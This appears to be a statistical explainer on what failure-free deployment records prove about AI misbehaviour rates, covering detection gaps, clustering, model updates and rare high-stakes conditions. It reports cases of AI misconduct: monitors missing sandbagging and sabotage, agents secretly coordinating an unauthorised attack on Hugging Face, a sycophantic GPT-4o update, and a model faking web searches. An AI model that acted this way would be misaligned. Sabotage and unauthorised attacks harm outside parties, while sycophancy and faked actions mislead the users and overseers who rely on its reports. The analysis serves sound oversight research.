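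The strength of this result depends on the unit. If the review would have recognised half the cases of misuse, the ceiling on misuse is about one in 22 million exchanges, or one in 8,300 people. People are the more natural unit, because Anthropic argues that a contractor would need weeks of repeated conversations to get meaningful help with a weapon. Those conversations would also give the review more chances to detect the misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the gap implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

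Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. A developer that investigated less would have a cleaner record, so comparing two companies by the number of incidents each has disclosed is risky. The company with more incidents may have a worse model, or it may have searched harder.

With delays this long, the latest part of a record deserves less weight. Suppose use is constant and incidents take three months to come to light. A clean year then contains only nine months of informative use, and the ceiling is a third higher than it appears. If use doubles every three months, more than half of the year's use falls in the final quarter, and the ceiling more than doubles. A developer citing a clean record could therefore end the record several months before the report date, but keep looking until that date for incidents that occurred in the months it covers.

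### When the gravest failures are hardest to notice

A monitor can be much more sensitive to some kinds of misbehaviour than to others, so a single sensitivity figure can mislead. Suppose a developer plants 90 insults and 10 acts of subtle sabotage, and its monitor catches all the insults but only one act of sabotage. The overall sensitivity is 91%, but for sabotage it is 10%. Using the overall figure would make the ceiling on sabotage about nine times too low.

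Some serious failures are easy to notice. If a model shut down a hospital's computers, someone would soon report it. But a model that gradually weakens research into its own safety might do great harm without any visible event. No user would complain, the security logs would look normal and the researchers would expect many of their ideas to fail anyway. Anthropic believes its monitoring has a high chance of catching most kinds of misalignment in an individual transcript, with the exception of strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could.

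The cause of a failure can also prevent its detection. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught the three incidents from its July disclosure. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries the company most, because the biased reasoning behind the model's actions also misled the monitors. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. But Anthropic built those in response to the incidents, so catching the same incidents is a fairly easy test.

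Anthropic also expects to notice a dangerous model because a model prepared to attack would probably do so more than once. If monitoring catches half of all attacks, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of five. To support the expectation of repeated attacks, the company calculates that, given many independent opportunities, even the attack rate that makes exactly one attack most likely would leave about a 63% chance of either no attack or at least two.

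That 63% is less reassuring than it seems, because more than half of it is the chance of no attack. At the same rate, the probabilities are about 37% for no attack, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. So 58% of the cases with at least one attack have only one, and this share is higher at lower rates. The argument works for models that attack often, but those are also the models that a clean record is best at ruling out.

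For a subtle failure, checking a few cases properly can give stronger evidence than scanning all of them. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 research results, and an automated monitor reads every one but would catch only one in a thousand cases of deliberate tampering. If it flags nothing, the ceiling on the tampering rate is about 30%. Suppose instead that people repeat 50 randomly chosen experiments from scratch and would recognise tampering 90% of the time. If they find none, the ceiling is about 6.5%, though they have checked only one result in 200.

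## When conversations are not independent trials

Even if a developer could see every failure, the zero-failure bound would still depend on conversations being independent trials. Two trials are independent if someone who already knows the failure rate can't predict the result of one any better by learning the result of the other. Draws from the urn of white and black balls are independent, but conversations with a language model often aren't. Thousands of them may begin with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a customer writes for the model), and users send many near-identical requests. Agents also share files and messages, so one agent's mistake can cause others to make mistakes.

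### A shared failure rate is not the problem

A million conversations are more than one trial, even though they all run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Similarly, draws from an urn are evidence about its contents because they all come from that urn. The standard calculation already assumes that all trials share one unknown failure rate. It leaves out clustering, which occurs when a model fails often in a few contexts and never in most others, and when many of the recorded conversations come from the same context.

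Suppose customers have built a great many workflows on a model, and one workflow in 1,000 contains instructions that make the model fail half the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 conversations each come from a different, randomly chosen workflow, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.7%. If they come from only ten randomly chosen workflows, with 1,000 conversations each, the chance is about 99%, because those ten will probably not include a bad one. The workflows vary equally in both cases, but an incident-free record in the second case is nearly worthless as evidence of a low overall failure rate because it covers so few of them.

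Software engineers have long known that failures cluster, and Salako and Zhao (2022) collect several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system that receives one tends to receive more. A failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next failure, and bad weather can keep an aircraft's software under stress for a long time. Language models have similar problems. A user who has found a troublesome subject may keep asking about it, an agent's early mistake stays in the text the agent works from, and an outage can leave thousands of agents with the same broken tool.

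### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians allow for clusters by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the clustered ones. For $n$ trials in clusters of size $m$, with a correlation $r$ between any two trials in the same cluster, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The denominator is called the design effect, and it comes from the variance of a cluster's total number of failures. If one trial has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for $m$ independent trials has variance $m\sigma^2$. Correlation adds $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of trials, for a total of $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)r]$. A failure rate estimated from $n$ clustered trials is therefore as uncertain as one estimated from $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent trials.

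Suppose a million clean conversations come from 1,000 customers, with 1,000 conversations each and a correlation of 0.01 between conversations with the same customer. The design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.01 = 10.99$, so the million conversations count as about 91,000 independent ones. The 95% ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 30,000. With perfect correlation, every conversation with a given customer would have the same outcome, so there would be only 1,000 independent trials, one per customer, and the ceiling would be 1 in 330.

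When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.01 is very strong. If the overall failure rate is $p$, the correlation within a cluster is $r$, and one conversation has failed, the chance that another in the same cluster fails is $p + r(1-p)$. With $p$ at one in a million and $r$ at 0.01, once one of a customer's conversations has failed, each of the others has about a 1% chance of failing, which is 10,000 times the average.

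More use by the same customers adds little to the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of clusters divided by $r$, or 100,000 here. If each customer went from a thousand conversations to a million, the total would grow to a billion, but the effective size would grow only from 91,000 to just under 100,000.

The design effect describes variance, whereas a zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all, so the formula is only an approximation for a clean record. The beta-binomial model gives that probability directly. It assumes that each cluster has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean $p$. With $\alpha = p(1-r)/r$ and $\beta = (1-p)(1-r)/r$, the probability that a cluster of $m$ trials contains no failures is

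$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

For 1,000 customers, raising this to the power of 1,000 and setting the result to 0.05 gives a ceiling of about 1 in 80,000. This is lower than the design effect's ceiling of 1 in 30,000 because the beta distribution spreads the failures over more customers, including many with very low failure rates, so a clean record is less likely to occur by luck. If a few customers' conversations fail 1% of the time and everyone else's never fail, the correlation is almost the same but the ceiling is 1 in 33,000.

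| How failures cluster among 1,000 customers | Effective trials | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| Beta-binomial, $r = 0.01$ | 239,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| A few customers at 1%, the rest at zero | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Design-effect formula, $r = 0.01$ | 91,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Each customer's conversations all fail or all succeed | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |

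The design-effect formula is slightly cautious here, so it is a reasonable first estimate. Finding $r$ is harder, because the developer cannot tell from a record without failures whether failures cluster. A milder, more common fault can give only a rough guide to $r$, as with the choice of unit. The developer also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Customers who copied their system prompt from the same template should probably count as one cluster.

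### When a longer clean run lowers confidence

An assessor may suspect that trials depend on one another without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao worked out how this suspicion affects conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with the beliefs an assessor can defend. They used a 1973 model by the statistician J. Klotz, in which each outcome depends on the one before. The overall probability of failure is $x$, and the probability of failure immediately after another failure is $\lambda$. If $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent. If $\lambda$ is higher, failures come in bursts, and if it is lower, they are more spread out than they would be by chance.

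The probability of $n$ clean trials is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $x$ is small, a long clean run counts as roughly $n(1-\lambda)$ independent trials. If half of all failures lead straight to another ($\lambda = 0.5$), a million clean uses count as about 500,000 independent trials, which is not a serious loss. But if $\lambda = 1$, the system either always fails or never does, and the probability of a clean run is $1-x$ however long the run is.

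*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes three hypothetical assessors who start out between 60% and 83% confident that a reactor's protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Each assigns a 5% chance to the test results being positively correlated and a 5% chance to their being negatively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the confidence each assessor can guarantee rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

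The other paper has a simpler case that is easy to calculate. An assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the assessor also gives a 5% chance of positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence changes like this:

| Clean demands | Assuming independence | With a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
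| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Ignoring doubt about whether demands are independent does little harm at first, but after a million demands without failure, it makes an assessor nearly certain that the system is reliable when the evidence guarantees almost no confidence. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed by then, but one whose failures all come together would almost certainly still have a clean record, even if it were too unreliable to accept. A longer clean run is therefore stronger evidence for the unreliable system over the one that fails independently. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen in practice if the tests are too easy or the software that checks the answers misses failures.

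Uncertainty about whether failures are negatively correlated makes almost no difference to the conclusion from a long run without incidents. An unreliable system whose failures are spread out would rarely produce such a run, so the run is good evidence that the system is not of that kind.

Confidence also does not collapse if the assessor has grounds to think the system may have no faults. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor's protection system is fault-free. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, confidence in the one-in-10,000 bound rises towards a limit of about 93%. To get above 99%, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt to about 0.7%. More clean results of the same kind can't do that, because a fault-free system and a perfectly correlated one would both keep producing them. More varied tests might help.

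A few failures can also increase confidence in safety. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, confidence eventually fell when the record was spotless, but it could rise towards certainty after some isolated fatal failures. A failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation, so the failure-free miles become informative again. The cars still have to drive further to reach the same confidence after each additional failure, and further still if failures occur back to back.

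These results are alarming partly because the method assigns the whole 5% to perfect correlation. Most people who doubt that conversations are independent probably suspect a weaker correlation. In the 75% example, confidence would never fall if the assessor could rule out values of $\lambda$ above 0.9. But ruling them out requires an argument about how the system fails, which the clean record doesn't provide.

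The Klotz model is also a poor fit for a busy chat service, because it makes each trial depend directly only on the one before. Conversations from one bad workflow will usually have thousands of unrelated conversations between them, so the model would treat them as nearly independent. The design effect handles this case better, since a cluster's members can be any distance apart in the sequence.

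### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

Repeated sampling gives some idea of how strongly language models' failures can cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts on risky subjects, three times each. The average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts. That is much closer to the 85.6% expected if each pair failed either every time or not at all than to the 63% or so expected if every response had been equally likely to fail.

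Failures were concentrated on certain prompts, most clearly for the least reliable model. It failed on 31.9% of its responses, but about two-thirds of its prompts produced no failures. If failures had been equally likely on every prompt, just under a third of its prompts would have had none.

Fitting the beta-binomial model to the combined results gives a correlation of about 0.8 between responses to the same prompt, though part of this comes from differences between the four models. In another version of the study, Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each model by giving it about 90 prompts 100 times each. At a correlation of 0.8, those 9,000 responses would count as only about 112 independent trials for estimating a model's overall failure rate. Broadwater warns that correlated responses can make the stated uncertainty too small, and calculates the error margins for one comparison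 by resampling whole prompts rather than single responses, which is the right approach for clustered data.

Ordinary chat probably has a lower correlation. Broadwater ran these tests at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so its answers to a repeated prompt are often very similar. The tests also counted gibberish and not refusing a request as failures, and these may cluster differently from sabotage. The 0.8 is therefore unsuitable for a deployment record, but it shows how high the correlation can be when the cluster is a single prompt.

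Broadwater also concludes that brief testing systematically underestimates how often models fail, which is misleading because the failure rate estimated from three samples per prompt is correct on average. However, three samples often miss which prompts fail occasionally. In the 90-prompt version, every model had fewer prompts with no failures after repeated sampling, and the estimated rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Repeating a prompt is a good way to find these intermittent failures, but finding new contexts in which a model fails requires new prompts.

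### Seven hundred failures with a common cause

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. Their transcripts cover agents that used the message board, so they show little about the many agents that never found it. The investigators also relied heavily on an AI model to analyse the transcripts, and caution that it made mistakes.

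The agents' decisions to attack were far from independent. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90%.

The agents had several things in common besides the board. About 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and many had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

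Messages also changed what individual agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and refused to join.

The agents' shared training and tasks probably mattered as well as their messages. Just before the test, OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the system the agents used to communicate. Within little more than a day of the restart, agents created two new boards, and Wijk and colleagues report that the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. Blocking messages would have limited how far one agent's discovery spread, but other agents could still have had the same idea separately.

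The agents also shared a set-up. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. All of a model's ordinary ChatGPT conversations therefore belong to one large cluster when they are used as evidence of how it behaves in other set-ups.

Clustering on this scale makes an average failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tests 30,000 agents and none attacks an outside company. If the agents were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack rate would be one in 10,000, or three attackers in another test of the same size. At that rate, the chance of twenty or more attackers in that test would be less than one in a billion. But the average is also three per test if one test in 233 produces 700 attackers and the others produce none. In that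 case, 99.6% of tests would have no attackers, compared with 5% if the agents were independent. When one cause can affect every agent in a test, the whole test is a single trial, and after one trial without an attack, the exact 95% upper bound on the probability that a test fails is 95%.

Although the average is the same, the worst event is very different. Three agents acting separately might each cause a small breach. The 700 agents shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues think the group on the board achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a very long run. The harm from 700 agents working together can therefore be much more than 700 times the harm from one.

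To judge this risk, a developer has to estimate how often a common cause will arise and how many agents it could affect at once. A clean record that covers enough separate tests or deployments puts some limit on the frequency, but it contains no failures from which to estimate the number of agents affected. A better guide to that is the number of agents that run on the same model at the same time and can reach the same systems. In July, that number could have been far higher than the 700 that joined the attack, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

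## When the model or its use changes during the record

The zero-failure bound also assumes stationarity, meaning that the failure rate was constant during the record and will stay the same afterwards. AI products rarely meet this assumption, because developers keep changing them and customers keep finding new uses for them. The product name usually stays the same through these changes.

Some changes alter $q(s)$, the probability of misbehaviour in situation $s$, while others alter only $\pi(s)$, the share of use that occurs in that situation. In this table, a situation is a particular request from a particular kind of user.

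| What changes | Failure rate in a given situation | Situations met |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can change everywhere at once | May change, as people bring harder work to a better model |
| System prompt | Can change, even with the same weights | Little effect |
| Tools and permissions | Can change, because new actions become possible | New kinds of task appear |
| Memory of past chats | Can change, because the same question arrives with a different history | Little effect |
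| Safeguards | Attempts may stay the same, but more or fewer of them do harm | Little effect |
| Mix of users | No effect | Changes |
| Length of tasks | No effect for a task of given length | Changes |

The division is partly a matter of convention. Someone interested only in the weights would count the system prompt and the memory as part of the situation, but a customer who wants to know whether the product is safe has to consider all seven.

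If only the mix of situations changes, the old record still gives a ceiling, though a higher one. A clean record of $n$ uses limits the overall failure rate, $\sum_s \pi(s)q(s)$, to about $3/n$. If the shares change to $\pi'(s)$, the new failure rate is

$$\sum_s \frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi(s)}\,\pi(s)\,q(s) \;\le\; \frac{3}{n}\,\max_s \frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi(s)}.$$

When the mix of situations changes, the ceiling on the model's failure rate rises by the same factor as the share of use that grew fastest. If overnight tasks grow from 1% of use to 5%, and no other share grows as fast, the ceiling becomes five times as high. If a situation never came up before, the old record puts no limit on how often the model fails in it.

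### Updates that changed behaviour

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that reached all users on Friday 25 April and made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

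Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, it did not announce it proactively, so an outsider counting clean conversations with GPT-4o would have had no reason to start a new count that Friday.

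The GPT-5.1 update, which came about three months after GPT-5, brought a fault that OpenAI had not been tracking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was 11 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

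Newer versions were not consistently better on familiar faults either. Hateful content rose from 11 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, fell to 18 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39 with GPT-5.4. In their study of driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can improve on average while some of its updates make it less reliable.

Behaviour also varied while a single model was in service. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT within and between deployments. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

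The researchers caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, which confounds the comparison. A "single deployment" was therefore a changing system, and the finding could reflect changes in the product, in its use, or both. Chance may also have contributed. If the roughly 200,000 sampled GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week would have had about 14,000, and a fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have turned up once or twice a week. Even so, a developer that starts a new count only when it releases a new model will probably miss many smaller changes.

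### Pooling the old version with the new

Suppose a model completes 90 million uses without an incident, its developer updates it, and the updated version completes another 10 million without one. Someone checked every use, and the uses were independent. If the update changed nothing relevant, all 100 million uses are evidence about the present system, and the ceiling is 3 incidents per 100 million. But if the update may have changed the model's disposition, only the last 10 million uses count, and the ceiling is ten times higher, at 3 per 10 million.

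The power prior is a statistical method for choosing something in between. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains that it raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Because the old record is clean, its likelihood is $(1-p)^{90{,}000{,}000}$, and raising that to the power $\delta$ gives the likelihood of $90\delta$ million clean uses. The combined record is therefore equivalent to $10 + 90\delta$ million uses of the new version.

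| Weight on the old record ($\delta$) | Equivalent uses | Ceiling per 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 30 |
| 0.1 | 19 million | 16 |
| 0.5 | 55 million | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 91 million | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100 million | 3 |

Choosing the weight is the hard part. According to the same study, analysts usually rely on expert opinion or on how much the old and new data conflict. But two clean records never visibly conflict, even if the update made the model much worse. Suppose the old version failed on average once in 300 million uses and the new one fails once in 30 million. The old version would have had a 74% chance of a clean record and the new one a 72% chance, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong.

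The records provide little evidence about how much weight the old one should get. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the chance of 10 million clean uses after the update is 90% if the old record has full weight and 82% if it has half. The new record is thus only 1.1 times as likely under full weight as under half. Larger samples do not fully solve the problem. Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for a broad class of models, the estimated weight does not settle at 1 as data accumulate, even if the old and new data are fully compatible, and that it settles at 0 if they differ at all.

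Choosing the weight therefore requires a judgement about the update. A developer who corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt can reasonably use a weight near 1, but one who retrained the model with a new reward signal needs a good argument for anything far above 0. Developers can also publish the ceilings for weights of 0 and 1, so that readers who disagree about the weight can see how much it affects the ceiling.

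Zhao and colleagues replace the weight with a probability that the new version is no worse than the old. Their assessor, who started 90% confident that a driverless car met its safety target, needed 69 million miles without a death to accept it. Suppose the maker then updates the car. If the assessor is certain the update made it no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million.

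That last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met its target but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version could start again and need only 69 million miles.

A longer record for the old version can even raise the requirement. With 80% confidence, the formula gives nearly 260 million miles for the new version if the old one has driven ten billion without a death. The least favourable explanation of this record is that the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. More miles without a death in the old version make this explanation more likely, because a merely good car would probably have had a fatal crash by then.

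An old record can lose most of its value even when the change looks favourable. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, where fewer of its journeys involve hazardous conditions. They object to the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. In their numerical example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones, a weight of about 0.12. The benefit of more winter scenarios levels off at a point that depends on the assessor's beliefs.

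A repair after an incident is also an update. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. By the rule of three, this holds if the failure comes in the first 58% of the planned run. After a later failure, restarting requires more clean uses.

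### When trust changes the conditions

A good record can change the conditions of use, because people who have seen an agent behave well for months tend to check it less and give it more to do. For instance, experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without approving each step. Anthropic also found that the tool's longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly across model releases, rather than jumping with each new model, and suggests growing trust as one of several reasons.

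*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. This is sensible, since nobody can approve every action of an agent that takes thousands, but performance under approval is weak evidence of how the agent will perform when it can act without approval.

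Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in a million tasks, and human reviewers stop 90% of these attempts. In ten million tasks, the expected number of harmful actions that get through is one, and the chance of none is 37%. If none gets through, the developer can estimate an upper limit on the rate of such actions of three per ten million tasks. If it removes the reviewers because of this result, the next ten million tasks should produce about ten harmful actions, although the model is the same. If the developer had counted blocked attempts as incidents, it would probably have seen about nine before removing the reviewers.

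Real reviewers may stop far fewer than 90%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 25.2% of survey respondents said their attention to agents was limited or had declined.

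Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. If the experiment's figures applied to real use, switching from human approval to auto mode would cut the number of dangerous commands that get through by a factor of about eight, with no change in the model. A record that spans that date would then combine two very different rates of harm. But the figures may not carry over to real use, since Anthropic published the experiment in support of its own product and the testers were not working on their own code.

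Users who trust a model may still supervise it. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening works only if the user notices the problem in time, and it cannot undo an irreversible action.

It is safer to extend trust in stages, as is done with new types of aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". An AI developer could first remove human approval from a small share of tasks and keep a separate count for them. The new count would start at zero, but it would come from the conditions in which the developer intends to use the model.

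### What monitoring for change can detect

A developer can detect changes in use fairly easily, without waiting for incidents, by tracking how long tasks last, which permissions agents have and how many sessions run without approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. If that share doubled, the company could see the change in its logs within days.

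A change in the rate of misbehaviour is much harder to detect when the misbehaviour is rare. To have about an 80% chance of recognising that the failure rate has doubled, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer who knows the old rate exactly needs enough uses to expect about nine incidents at that rate. That is 90,000 uses for a fault that occurs once in 10,000, but 900 million for one that occurs once in 100 million. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days because it was common and users could see it.

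New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to rule out, because nobody has a test for them. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour and found none. They assumed the search would find anything that occurred at least ten times, which let them rule out new kinds more frequent than about one in 35,000. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur about 2,900 times in 100 million responses.

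A developer can also watch for near misses, such as when people step in to stop an agent. These happen more often than serious incidents, but their rate depends on the people as well as the agent. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to using the rate at which safety drivers take over from driverless cars, because drivers who trust a car more may be slower to intervene. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had evidently become more useful, but staff may also have become more willing to leave it alone. To separate these effects, a company could have reviewers examine a random sample of sessions every month under the same rules, with the same number of staged failures mixed in each time.

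## Everyday use and rare high-stakes conditions

Even if a model and its users never changed, most of its record would consist of ordinary requests. High-stakes conditions are those in which misbehaviour would do serious harm, such as when a model has broad access to a company's systems and nobody checks its work. They may be so rare that even a very long incident-free record contains only a handful of them.

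### The operational profile

In 1993, John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, described the operational profile, the mix of situations a system meets in use. His example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a telephone service that forwards calls to wherever the subscriber is. Handling faxes made up 17% of the service's profile, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. When tests follow these proportions, the failure rate in testing estimates the rate customers will experience.

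Musa also adjusted how often the tests ran to account for critical operations. A record of ordinary use has no such adjustment, so it includes rare but critical situations only as often as they happen to come up in customers' use.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an image classifier to show why a reliability figure holds only for the profile on which it was measured. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will correctly report an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats will correctly report 86% for the same classifier. In Germany, which has roughly three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

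Clean records have the same limitation. According to *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, drawing any confidence from failure-free tests requires assuming, among other things, that each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in real use.

### Trials inside a rare condition

If a condition makes up a share $w$ of use, $n$ uses contain about $nw$ trials of it. Applying the rule of three to those trials alone gives a 95% ceiling on the failure rate inside the condition:

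$$q \approx \frac{3}{nw}.$$

After a billion clean conversations, the ceiling on a model's overall failure rate is three in a billion. But if only one conversation in ten million combined broad access with no supervision, the record contains about 100 such conversations, and the ceiling on the failure rate in them is 3%. A model that misbehaved in 2% of such conversations would have had about a 13% chance of a clean record in all 100, because $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$.

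| Share of use | Trials in a billion conversations | 95% ceiling inside the condition | Chance of a clean record if the model fails in 2% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | Negligible |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.3% | Negligible |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 95% | 98% |
| Never occurred | 0 | No ceiling | 100% |

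These figures assume that the trials were independent and that someone would have noticed any failure. With so few trials, clustering can raise the ceiling a lot. If all 100 trials came from five customers, each with a workflow that either always fails or never does, there would be only five independent trials and the ceiling would be 45%.

Suppose the developer then launches an agent that normally works with broad access and no supervision, which raises the condition's share of use a thousandfold, to one in 10,000 conversations. The next billion conversations will contain about 100,000 trials. A model that fails in 2% of them will misbehave about 2,000 times, compared with an expected two times in the previous billion, even though the model is no worse than before and the old record was accurate.

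The developer would at least find out quickly, though from a real failure in a high-stakes setting. The first failure would come after about 50 trials on average, or half a million conversations, which is less than five hours of use at a billion conversations a year.

### Reweighting an old record

A developer who expects the mix of use to change can reweight the old results by calculating the failure rate for each situation and averaging these rates, weighting each by its expected share of use. Both of Wiesbrock's testers would have gotten 90.7% if they had weighted their results by the real proportions of cats and dogs.

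Reweighting corrects the proportions, but it can't add missing data. The tester with 900 cat photographs and 100 dog photographs has to give the dogs a weight of about 43%, so chance variation in the dog photographs accounts for about 93% of the variance in the reweighted accuracy. In general, most of the error comes from situations that had few trials in the old record but make up a large share of the new use.

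The same problem appears when there are no failures at all, because the ceiling rises by the same factor as the share of use that grew fastest. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive an equivalent bound for nuclear protection systems that face several classes of demand. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class that had the fewest tests relative to its future share. If class $i$ has $n_i$ clean tests and a future share $p_i$, the 95% ceiling on the overall failure rate is therefore about

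$$3 \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

In their numerical example, 3,000 tests produce no failures, but only six of those tests come from the rarest class, which is expected to make up 0.2% of use. If real use follows the same proportions as the tests, the ceiling on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of use, the formula puts the ceiling at about 5% (an exact calculation gives 4%). By the formula, the 3,000 tests then limit the failure rate only as tightly as about 59 failure-free tests that matched real use, because the rare class's share is 51 times larger but it still has only six tests.

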